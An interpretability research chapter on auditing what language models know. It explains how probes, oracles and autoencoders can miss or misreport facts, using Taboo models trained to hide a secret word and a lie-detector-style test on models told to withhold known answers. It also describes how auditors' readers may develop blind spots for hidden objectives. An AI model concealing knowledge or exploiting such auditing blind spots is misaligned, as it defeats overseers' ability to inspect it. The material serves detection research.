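Converting the activation at the end of "Iron Man" into likely words produced a list that included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". On this account, the activation at the end of "Middlemarch" may already contain Eliot's name, along with much else about the novel, while at the end of the question her name should appear only in the upper layers.

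Those experiments used models from 2019 and 2021, and later work complicates the account. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLPs do. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because cutting out those attention layers had little effect in one test, but they judged that test too weak and relied on a stronger intervention.

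Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how much processing the subject needs. They froze the subject's activation at one layer by copying it into every higher layer, then looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. That layer was 4.6 on average in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, though some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers. Most facts required processing by several layers, often with gaps between them, so no single layer held the fact. For about four facts in five, they also found a second, deeper set of layers that could do the same job.

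An average of 4.6 means only that the model needs no further processing at the subject's position. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the answer there, so it doesn't establish that layer 5 of Llama is a good tap. Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract an attribute often themselves encode links between subjects and attributes. The activation at layer 5 might therefore contain little more than a clear representation of *Middlemarch*, which later heads turn into "Eliot".

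### Four checks

No single test settles whether a fact was in the activations at the tap. Running the reader again on different activations takes the least work, so it makes sense to start there.

| Check | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Try other layers and positions | The reader can report the fact from some tap | The reader may be unable to report it from any tap |
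| Train a probe at the original tap | The activations contain information that identifies the answer | The information may be in a form the probe can't use |
| Insert the activation into another prompt | The target model can reach the answer from that activation | The model may also need activations from elsewhere |
| Remove or swap the information | The model's answer depends on it | The model may have another copy, or another route to the answer |

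### Moving the tap

A reader sometimes works better on a layer other than the one it was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing trained an autoencoder on activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tried it on the Taboo models. For six of the secret words ("snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag"), it produced the word more reliably from early-layer activations than from layer 24. They chose these six from 20 because the words showed this effect, so early layers aren't generally better. A version of the autoencoder that received activations from layers 8 to 35 together was more sensitive to the early signals and did about as well or better on their other tests.

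Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on different layers and got the best overall results at layer 22, which is 62 percent of the way through the model. Using five neighboring layers together worked even better. A tester with no other information could start there, but a layer that works well on average can be the wrong one for a particular fact.

The choice of token position matters at least as much. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports on tests in which released autoencoders read 12 models that hide a secret word. The descriptions named the word at only 14 to 27 percent of positions, so a tester who read one position at random would usually miss it. But informative positions are often predictable. The experimenters ranked positions by features of the chat's structure, such as whether a token was in the user's message or the model's reply. On three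 of their four datasets, reading the top 5 percent of positions achieved 95.8 percent of the success rate of reading all of them.

How many positions to include depends on how widely the information is spread. The oracle tested by Bauer and colleagues needed many activations, rather than one, to explain why a model was changing its line of reasoning. Averaging activations can help or hurt. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of the Taboo models named the secret word mostly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over a wider window diluted the signal. They also found that when Qwen3-8B had invented a record it couldn't find, signs of the invention were about equally common throughout the made-up passage, and averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage.

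If the reader names Eliot at another tap, it can evidently express the fact, so the miss more likely came from the choice of the original tap. But searching many taps also gives the reader more chances to be correct by chance. If it names the right author by chance on 1 percent of reads, 100 independent reads will include at least one correct answer about 63 percent of the time. To account for this, the tester should choose the tap using one set of facts, score the reader on another, and run the same search on a model that lacks the facts.

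### Probing the original tap

A linear probe tests the original activations without relying on the reader. The tester trains it to predict the author from activations on questions about some novels, then tests it on other novels, so that it can't succeed just by memorizing which author goes with each title.

A probe can also score well by learning patterns that have nothing to do with the fact. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. The experimenter gives each word a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Since they mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. The difference between its two scores is its selectivity:

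selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that identifies the right author 70 percent of the time has a selectivity of only 10 points if it also gets random labels right 60 percent of the time, but 60 points if it gets them right 10 percent of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something else. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech, which is a good reason to start with a linear one.

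The control should test for the shortcut the tester suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether inserting an activation from a chain of written reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The experimenters shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 original probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. For novels, the equivalent is to shuffle the authors among books with the same period and setting. A probe that detects only a provincial English setting will do no better on the real authors than on the shuffled ones.

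A control can fail if it contains near-duplicates. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto scored probes against activations that were supposed to come from unrelated documents. The probes still beat chance because neighboring entries in the dataset often came from the same document. Pairing entries half a dataset apart brought the score down to chance.

A probe that passes these tests shows that the activations contained information about the author, which is enough to establish a reader gap, but the model may not have used that information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes models that track nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, distances within the nested structure, and the bracket the model had to close next. Deleting the depth and distance information barely affected performance, while blocking the model's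 attention to the bracket it had to close made performance collapse.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B. The experimenters used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler features, to find which features the probe relied on. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 percent of the model's outputs, compared with 6 percent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones. A probe can even find the correct answer when the model gets it wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer found the correct answer on 73.9 percent of trials where the model chose a wrong one, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

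A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the author, but not whether the model uses it. The probe therefore refutes a reader's description of the activations as containing nothing about the author, but it can't refute a description of the model as not using the author's identity.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. The probe may have had too few training examples, or the information may be spread over several positions or stored in a form that a linear probe can't extract. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from models that count objects in images. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only weakly from the objects' activations, yet those activations influenced the model's answer. In the final layers, probes recovered the count accurately, but the activations no longer influenced the answer.

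### Letting the target model decode the activation

The tester can also insert the activation into another prompt, as in Patchscopes, and see whether the target model can answer from it. Suppose the tester copies the activation at the end of "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" into a prompt with an instruction to repeat a name, and the model writes "George Eliot". Her name may have been in the activation, or the later layers may have supplied it, as with France and Paris.

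Repeating the insertion with an activation from "How long is *Middlemarch*?" helps separate these possibilities. If only the activation from the authorship question produces "George Eliot", the title alone can't explain the result. Inserting the activation at a late layer also helps, because the model then has fewer layers in which to add anything.

Failure to restore an answer is hard to interpret, as experiments by Hochman and colleagues show. When they replaced the subject's activations with another subject's from the layer where processing was complete, the model lost the correct answer in more than 99 percent of cases, so those activations were necessary. But when they inserted the completed activation into the higher layers and kept the other subject's activations in the lower ones, the model still failed to recover the answer for 44.5 percent of facts in Llama and 56 percent in Qwen.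 For those facts, the model also needed activations from earlier layers.

They then tried Patchscopes on subjects whose names span several tokens, inserting the activations at every layer of the reading prompt. Patchscopes recovered the full name for only 12.9 percent of facts in Llama and 9.1 percent in Qwen, even though the models had correctly answered questions about all of these subjects. A tester who took each failed insertion to mean that the fact was absent would excuse many of the reader's misses when the facts may have been in the activations.

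### Removing or swapping the information

To find out whether the model's answer depends on information at the tap, the tester has to change that information. Elazar and colleagues used a probe to locate the direction that encodes a property, removed it from the activations, and measured how far performance fell, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts. For a single direction d of length 1, the removal is

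h′ = h − (h · d)d

The new activation h′ has no component along d. Suppose d separates Eliot from other novelists. If the model stops naming her after the tester removes d, but still names her after the tester removes a random direction instead, the model was probably using that information at the tap. As with Harding's Use criterion, the removal has to leave the title intact.

Swapping the whole activation is simpler but proves less. If the tester replaces the activation at "Middlemarch" with one from *Jane Eyre* and the model answers "Charlotte Brontë", the model used something at that position, but it may have been only the title. The replacement experiments by Hochman and colleagues have the same limitation.

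If the model gives the same answer after the change, it may still have been using the information, because it may already have passed a copy to a later position. For about half of the facts in Llama and 64 percent in Qwen, at least one of the layers required for the answer had to send information about the subject onward. The model may also reconstruct the fact through one of the alternative sets of layers. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether models use these alternatives when nobody interferes with them, but a removal test does interfere, so it could cause the model to use them.

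### Storage gaps and readout gaps

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* applies several of these checks to a released autoencoder. Dingeto's "readout gap" is the same as a reader gap, but his "storage gap" differs from a model gap because a fact missing from the activation may still be in the model's weights or at another tap.

The autoencoder reads layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions of ordinary web text and had a language model change each one to a false alternative while leaving the rest of the description alone. He then measured the effect on reconstruction:

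drop for claim c = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

Here z is the description and r is the similarity between the rebuilt activation and the original, scaled so that a mismatched pair scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1 percent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, the shares were 4.2 and 1.6 percent. Paraphrased descriptions kept 89 percent of the score, while masking their content words left only 4 percent. The reconstruction evidently depended much more on the general topic than on individual details.

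Dingeto treats 2 percent as a lower bound because the test misses some information that is in the activation. In a control test with a topic known to be in the activation, his method recovered the topic only 28 percent of the time. The edits also need checking, because one language model often rewrote surrounding text along with the claim, which made the share of claims that mattered look about seven times as high.

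This result alone doesn't show that the details were missing from the activations, since the autoencoder could have left them out. Dingeto argues for a storage gap using probes, which recovered specific facts from a single position about 6 percent of the time and the general topic about 18 percent of the time, after correction for guessing. Probing other positions, or other layers from 16 to 27, didn't improve the 6 percent figure.

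But probes can miss information that is in an activation, and these did. Dingeto took 316 of the autoencoder's false claims where the true value was a single token, and applied the model's final output step directly to earlier layers. The true value was among the top 50 candidates in 0.6 percent of cases at the autoencoder's layer and 10.1 percent near the top of the network. A probe at that later layer found it in only 6 percent. Still, neither method found most of the true values, so Dingeto's conclusion that the activations largely lacked them seems reasonable.

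These were details of the text the model was reading, not facts it had learned in training. A model can retrieve such details from earlier tokens, so each activation doesn't have to contain all of them. Their absence is therefore weak evidence about whether Eliot's name would be present at the end of a question whose answer is that name.

Another sign that information may be absent from the activations is that a better reader doesn't recover it. Bazzani and Mossing found that improving their autoencoder, or training it beyond 100 iterations, didn't improve its results on tests of whether a misleading mark had influenced an answer and how old a blog's author was. They suspect that the activations contain little information about either.

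To study cases where the contents are known, Dingeto also trained small eight-layer models on artificial stories. In the marketplace scenario, a program filled in a customer, a shop, an item, a payment and an outcome. Dingeto tapped the activation after the customer, shop and item had appeared but before the payment and outcome, so it couldn't contain those last two details. In this scenario, the descriptions gave decodable details correctly only 15 to 26 percent of the time. Guessing among the available options would have been right 5 to 10 percent of the time, so the autoencoder conveyed some information, but there was a clear reader gap because it conveyed less than half of what a probe could find.

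It also made confident claims about details the model hadn't reached yet. In one story from a second scenario, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94, because the reconstructor had learned to map the wrong words to the right vector. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that hadn't trained alongside the verbalizer, the share of such details that affected the score fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent.

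Dingeto closed the gap by training the target model further, which made the chosen details fully decodable. New autoencoders then stated them correctly almost every time. So a reader may miss a fact partly because the model encodes it faintly, even when a probe can find it. The same approach worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. There, 44 percent of the words a new autoencoder reported were correct, compared with 6 percent without the additional training. At the same recall, a probe was right about 80 percent of the time. Patching these activations barely changed the model's behavior, so making information decodable had not made the model depend on it.

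### Sorting the misses

The probe results can now put limits on the number of reader gaps among the 190 missed facts. Suppose each question has ten equally likely answers, and a probe trained on other facts identifies the right answer for 95 of the 190. Some of its correct answers will be luck. If d is the share of missed facts that the probe can really decode, and it guesses on the rest, then

d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.5

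This gives a d of about 0.44, so roughly 84 of the misses are reader gaps. The other 106 are unresolved because the probe may have missed information that was in the activation. Moving the tap may explain some of them, and removal tests may show that the model was using others in a form the probe couldn't read.

If all 190 missed facts were in the activations the reader received, its recall is 310/500, or 62 percent. If only 84 of them were, its recall is 310/394, or about 79 percent, provided that its 310 correct reports came from those activations. Publishing both figures shows how much of the apparent failure may be due to facts the reader never received.

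## Readers that hold a fact and do not report it

In the scoring example, about 84 of the 190 facts the reader missed were in the activations it received, so the failure occurred inside the reader. A reader is also a neural network, so a tester can probe it and remove parts of it, as they would with the target model. Bersia and Gaintseva did this with oracles that failed to name a secret word, tracing the word from the target's activations to the oracle's output.

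### The Taboo models

The targets were Taboo models, which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They chose 20 common nouns and had a language model write conversations about each one, in which an assistant gives hints and a user asks for more or guesses wrongly. The noun never appears. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 2 9B on the conversations for each noun. The "moon" model's hints, for example, describe a solitary traveler that waxes and wanes.

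These models never gave their words when asked directly. But another language model, shown one hint at a time, guessed the word correctly 54.5 percent of the time, and for 95 percent of the models it guessed correctly at least once in ten attempts.

Good hints don't quite prove that a model represents the word. Its training consisted of hints, so it might have learned to describe the moon without connecting the description to "moon". In a second, more convincing test, Cywiński and colleagues ran three rounds of play, then began the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" and let the model finish the sentence. It supplied the right word 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent without those rounds.

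### Three kinds of oracle

Bersia and Gaintseva trained their own Taboo models from Qwen3-8B, using the secret words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". For each word, they trained cooperative models, which give clues, and strict models, which refuse attempts to extract the word. For each word and type, they trained one model on Taboo data alone and another on an equal mix of Taboo data and ordinary chat.

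They then trained oracles with the recipe and questions that Karvonen and colleagues used. The oracles differed only in which model supplied the training activations:

- The original-model oracle learned from unmodified Qwen3-8B.
- A same-word oracle learned from a model with the same secret word as the target.
- An other-word oracle learned from a model with a different secret word.

The same-word oracle did worst, even though it was trained on the model it reads. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the secret word, averaged over the five words.

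| Target model | What the target was doing | Original-model oracle | Other-word oracles | Same-word oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, Taboo data only | Giving a clue | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Cooperative, Taboo data only | Answering an attempt to extract the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Cooperative, Taboo data only | Thinking about the word without saying it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Cooperative, Taboo data only | Giving a fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
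| Cooperative, half ordinary chat | Giving a clue | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Strict, Taboo data only | Giving a clue | 44% | 39% | 37% |

The neutral replies, such as "I understand", are the best control for text inversion. When the target gives a clue, an oracle could recover the clue and guess the word from it, as the other language model did. A neutral reply contains no clue and is the same for every target, so the original-model oracle's 68 percent must come from something else in the activations. Both other kinds of oracle did very badly on neutral replies, so training on any Taboo model damaged this ability. The same-word oracle did even worse than the other-word oracles. On the "moon" model, its median rank for "moon" among all possible next tokens was 616, compared with about 20 for the other-word oracles.

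The difference between same-word and other-word oracles is large only for cooperative models trained purely on Taboo data. It falls to seven percentage points when half of the data is ordinary chat, and to two for the strict models. The main result of 94, 71 and 35 percent comes from the condition where the difference is largest.

A more direct comparison comes from a model that Bersia and Gaintseva trained to hide two secret words, "leaf" and "moon". They gave the same activations from this model to three oracles. The table shows the average probability each oracle assigned to each word when the model was giving a clue.

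| Oracle's training activations came from | Probability of "leaf" | Probability of "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| The "leaf" model | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| The "moon" model | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Each word gets its lowest probability from the oracle trained on the model that hid it. The activations are identical, so the target can't be causing the difference. The paper states that the "moon" oracle gives "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", but its figures show the reverse. "Moon" is easier to read, so the fair comparison is between oracles on the same word.

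### Following the word through the oracle

The first possibility to rule out is that the activations don't contain the word. The near-perfect probes on the Taboo models don't rule this out, because they were trained and tested on the same fine-tuned models. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained probes on one type of Taboo model and tested them on others. They report strong transfer, which a quirk of a single model wouldn't explain.

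A further test doesn't need a probe. They subtracted the original model's average activation from the Taboo model's:

δ = average activation of the Taboo model − average activation of the original model

They then applied the model's final output step to δ, which ranks every token by how strongly δ points toward it. For the cooperative models trained only on Taboo data, "leaf", "moon" and "wave" ranked in the top ten of about 152,000 tokens when the model was giving a clue. "Flag" ranked around 22nd and "book" around 965th. With shuffled labels, the typical rank was about 78,000.

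The strongest evidence is that the original-model oracle named the word 94 percent of the time from the same tap. This rules out a missing word and a badly chosen tap, and establishes a reader gap for the same-word oracle without a probe.

Probes on the oracle's activations suggest that the word also gets from the target's activations into the oracle's own processing. At layer 33 of 36, they identified the target's word about 93 percent of the time in the same-word oracles and 94 percent in the original-model oracle, where chance is 20 percent. These figures pool all five words, so the oracle's own word could be harder to decode than the rest. But that word makes up a fifth of the examples, so even if the probes got every other word right, they must have identified it at least 65 percent of the time.

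This step is less secure than it looks, because some of the probes' 93 percent accuracy may come from recognizing the target model rather than its word. The probes were again trained and tested on the same target models, and they were still right 60 to 70 percent of the time on unrelated questions, where no oracle ever named the word.

The second problem is that the probes read an average over the tokens of the oracle's own answer. If an oracle always answers "tree" when it reads the "leaf" model, a probe can identify that model from the word "tree". The appendix adds to this concern. It says the target's activations enter the oracle at layer 18, whereas the recipe from Karvonen and colleagues inserts them after the second layer. The probes were about 98 percent accurate at layer 4. If the activations did enter at layer 18, layer 4 could contain information about them only through words the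 oracle had already written. Probing the position just before the answer would avoid this problem.

The third step looks for where the word drops out of contention. Bersia and Gaintseva applied the oracle's final output step to its earlier layers and compared the word's rank in two oracles:

Δ = log₁₀(rank in the Taboo-trained oracle / rank in the original-model oracle)

A Δ of 0 means both oracles rank the word the same, and a Δ of 2 means its rank is 100 times worse in the Taboo-trained oracle. Δ was small in the early layers, began to increase around the middle, and grew sharply toward the end. By layer 33, the median rank of "leaf" was 3 in the original-model oracle, between 15 and 367 in the four oracles for other words, and 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle.

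So the "leaf" oracle has a particular problem with "leaf", beyond the general damage from training on a Taboo model. The layer where the problem starts is harder to identify, because early layers may encode a word in a form that the final output step can't decode. The two oracles would then look alike at those layers even if they differed.

The oracle's confidence doesn't reveal the problem either. When the "leaf" oracle read the "leaf" model giving a clue, its top answer had an average probability of 0.86, while "leaf" had 0.28. Keeping only answers that agree across repeated samples, as Bauer and colleagues did with Taboo models, could therefore select the wrong word.

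### Removing part of the oracle's training

The last step tests whether the oracle's training causes the failure. The training leaves Qwen3-8B's original weights unchanged and adds a small learned change to each layer, called a LoRA update. Bersia and Gaintseva switched off this update in six layers at a time and kept it in the others, using 20 activations per word from targets that were giving clues.

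Switching off layers 0 to 5 reduced the word's probability almost to zero, presumably because the oracle needs those changes to read activations or answer in the right form. Switching off layers 18 to 23 helped most for four of the five words. For "book", switching off layers 12 to 17 helped slightly more. The final column below comes from a larger sample, so it allows only a rough comparison.

| Word | Same-word oracle, intact | Without the update in layers 18–23 | Original-model oracle |
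|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| flag | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| leaf | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| moon | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| wave | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

"Flag" and "moon" recover almost completely, but "leaf" recovers less than halfway. The intervention shows that the oracle could have given each word more probability from the same activations, and that its training was keeping that probability low. It is better evidence than the probes because it changes the oracle's output.

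The improvement from switching off layers 18 to 23 doesn't show that these layers suppress the secret word specifically. Each oracle read only the target with its own word, so switching them off might also have helped it read other words. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle represents the word but fails to output it. But if the activations enter at layer 18, layers 18 to 23 are the first to process them, and the fault could instead be in how the oracle takes in the information.

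### Why training might create a blind spot

None of the oracle's training questions asked for the secret word. If the word left a trace in every activation, the trace was the same whatever the right answer was, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it.

The results on unrelated questions mostly fit this explanation. In the cooperative models trained purely on Taboo data, the difference vector δ still ranked "leaf", "moon" and "wave" in the top 1,000 tokens when the target was answering an unrelated question, such as an arithmetic one. No secret word reached the top 8,000 in the cooperative models trained partly on chat, or the top 5,000 in the strict models, and the blind spot was much weaker in both groups. The exception is "book", which ranked only about 47,000th on unrelated questions. The same-word oracle still named it less often than the other-word oracles did, in 45 percent of cases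 compared with 78 percent.

The oracle might instead have inherited the target model's training never to say the word. The paper's main text describes each oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, which would make this likely, but the appendix describes it as an update to plain Qwen3-8B, which would rule it out. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by training an oracle that starts from the original weights on a Taboo model's activations, and then doing the reverse.

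Training a reader on models with secrets can improve it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, autoencoders read the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's. They named the secret word for most models, and further training on such differences improved their results on Taboo models they had not seen. An autoencoder is trained to describe the vector well enough to rebuild it, so training doesn't reward it for leaving out a constant trace. But the improvement was measured on new words, so it doesn't show how well the autoencoders read the words they had trained on.

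The evidence for the blind spot comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, five words and one training method. The blind spot may not extend to ordinary facts, because a Taboo model uses its secret in every game, whereas a model retrieves the author of *Middlemarch* only when the text calls for it. If the background explanation is right, readers are most likely to fail to report knowledge that the target carries all the time, such as a standing objective.

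### Testing knowledge that was present during the reader's training

Karvonen and colleagues' tests on planted knowledge would miss this kind of blind spot, because the secrets were absent from their oracles' training. But when an auditor trains an oracle on a production model, any concealed knowledge already in the model is present throughout training.

An experimenter can test for this by planting the knowledge first, training one reader on the resulting model and another on the model from before the planting, and comparing the two readers on the same activations. Bersia and Gaintseva report that one oracle took about 18 hours to train on a single A100 processor, so the comparison is practical for a small model. For a production model, the nearest equivalent to the second reader is one trained on an earlier version of the model.

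A tester with an unexplained denial can then work through the following steps:

1. Look at the probability and rank the reader gives the right answer, as well as the answer it prints, in case the denial is only a default "No".
2. Give the same activations to a reader trained on a different version of the target. If it names the fact, and doesn't name it from a model that lacks the fact, the denial is a reader gap. If it fails too, return to the target and check the tap.
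3. Have the failing reader look for other facts of the same kind. If it misses most of them, it is probably a poor reader in general. If it misses only facts that were present in its training activations, suspect a blind spot.
4. Probe the reader just before it writes its answer, using different target models to train and test the probe. Success suggests that the information got into the reader. Failure is inconclusive.
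5. Compare the right answer's rank, layer by layer, with its rank in a reader that succeeds.
6. Switch off the reader's training update in a few layers at a time. Repeat this on a fact the reader already reports and on a target that lacks the missing fact. If the answer becomes more likely on the second target as well, the change has only made the reader more inclined to say that word.

The first three steps require only the readers' outputs and scores, and they are enough to decide whether the denial counts as a reader gap. The later steps require access to the reader's weights and help explain the failure. If switching off some layers makes the reader name the fact, the tester should still score the original denial as a miss, because an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have had no reason to switch them off.

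## Knowledge the model holds but does not show in its answers

A reader can also report more than the target model's behavior shows. For example, the target may name the wrong author of a novel while an oracle reports that the target knows the right one. The oracle may still be right, because a model can fail to state what it knows. The question's format may cause the error, or the model may favor one answer whatever the question. Its training may never have taught it to state such things, or it may be concealing what it knows. In all of these cases, grading against behavior counts a correct report as a hallucination and understates the reader's precision.

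### Answers lost at the last step

Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions from Villuri and colleagues. Each question gave some premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions did. The other half were valid conclusions with one change in meaning, such as an added "not", so always answering "yes" gave the model an accuracy of exactly 50 percent. A probe trained on 29 logical structures and tested on a thirtieth, with each structure held out in turn, reached an AUC of 0.964.

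Most of that information got as far as the model's output scores. The model prints "yes" when the margin

m = score of "yes" − score of "no"

is above zero. The margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, but it was positive on every trial, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cutoff, with the new value chosen on other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81 percent. Four worked examples in the prompt did almost exactly as well, and letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90 percent. So a reader reporting that this model had registered the flaw in an invalid conclusion would have contradicted its answer all 600 times, and might have been right most of the time.

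It is less clear what the model had registered. Villuri and colleagues also trained probes on activations from prompts without the premises, and these still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the matching probe with the premises. Much of the signal therefore comes from the candidate conclusion itself, perhaps because a negated sentence often sounds implausible on its own. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the one with premises reached 0.915. The model was checking some conclusions against the premises, but "the model knows this doesn't follow" may overstate what it had computed about the others.

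The answer format also hid what larger models knew. Qwen3-8B scored 84.8 percent, below the 4-billion-parameter version's 93.2 percent, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". When it had to choose between the two, its accuracy was 94.3 percent. When "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4-billion-parameter model's AUC fell to 0.03 under one ordering of the options, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. A tester who used only that format might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

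### Facts the model fails to retrieve

A better format doesn't help if the right answer never comes up. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that doesn't depend on what the model writes. They collect right and wrong candidate answers to a question, score every candidate, and calculate

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

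The scores can come from the model's outputs or from a probe on its activations. The model counts as having hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher K than any score based on outputs.

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the candidates by the probability of generating them put the right answer higher in three pairs, for a K of 0.375, while the probe did so in all eight.

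The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so that it would learn a general difference between right and wrong answers rather than the facts in the test. For every model and relation, the probe's K was higher than the best score from outputs, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

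On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the candidates by hand, and on 9 percent of questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Luck may explain some of these cases, since the right answer can easily rank first by chance when there are few wrong ones. With the six candidates in the Volvo example, random scores would give a perfect ranking once in 15 attempts. But luck is much less likely with longer lists, and the result casts doubt on any "unknown" label based on repeated sampling, including the one in SliCK, which relied on 170 answers per question.

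*Inside-Out* tested fairly small models, and large models may hold an even greater share of the facts they get wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) classifies 95 to 98 percent of its test facts as encoded in frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The same models failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts directly, and 11 to 12 percent even when they could think first. Since at most 5 percent of the facts were missing, at least four in five of those the models failed to recall directly were encoded. A tester who assumed that such a model lacked every fact it got wrong would therefore be mistaken about most of them, though these figures depend on how the study decides that a fact is encoded.

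### Things an assistant has no reason to say

Some information helps a model predict text, but nobody trains the model to state it. For example, an English essay may contain traces of its writer's first language that help the model predict the next word, but an assistant seldom needs to guess where a writer comes from. Bazzani and Mossing built three tests of such knowledge, using 849 essays by writers with one of nine native languages, 996 book excerpts from three historical periods, and 901 blog posts by people in three age groups. They removed any document that stated or directly implied the answer.

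Qwen3-8B answered 32 wordings of a question about each attribute, once with the document and once with only an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight of the activations the document had produced. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the descriptions. Grading the autoencoder against Qwen3-8B's answers about the documents would therefore have penalized some correct descriptions.

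Bazzani and Mossing take this as evidence of latent knowledge in Qwen3-8B, but part of the improvement may come from the autoencoder. Its verbalizer first learned from summaries in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the two or three features of each passage most useful for predicting the next word. That training could have taught the verbalizer to recognize signs of a writer's background in words it had recovered by text inversion. The text does contain such signs, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. Qwen3-8B also received eight sampled descriptions for each activation, which gave it several attempts. A useful test would be to train another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same summaries but let it read the text instead of the activations. If its descriptions were just as useful, the improvement would come from the training and not from anything hidden in the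 target.

A model's activations may also represent what it knows separately from what it is about to say. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports probes for whether a model knows that a mathematical problem is solvable and for whether it says so. Both kinds of probe worked well above chance but relied on different directions in the activations, and what the model says was easier to decode in every model. An activation reader might therefore detect the coming answer instead of the knowledge. Because its output would match the model's behavior, the tester would mark it correct even when the answer fails to express what the model knows.

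### Knowledge the model conceals

A model's wrong answer can look the same whether the model is deliberately withholding the right answer or doesn't know it. Police examiners have a similar problem with suspects who deny everything. In the Concealed Information Test, they present the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts this test by showing a model a question with several possible answers and reading from its activations which one it recognizes as correct.

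He tested the method on eight models instructed to contradict what they knew. It identified the concealed answer 70 to 87 percent of the time. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, it picked the right answer 28 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When he strengthened the recognition signal at a wrong option, one model chose that option 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random changes. This suggests that the model uses the signal, though most of its choices didn't follow it.

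The difference between the two rates is useful for grading, but it doesn't settle individual facts. Take 80 percent for facts the model knows and 30 percent for facts it doesn't. If the method picks the right answer to a question that the model got wrong, the odds that the model knows it rise by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. For a whole set of such questions, a tester can estimate the share u that the model knows from

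share of right picks = 0.8u + 0.3(1 − u)

If the method picks the right answer to 45 percent of these questions, u is about 0.3. This estimate assumes the method works equally well on facts the model hides and facts it fails to retrieve, which nobody has shown.

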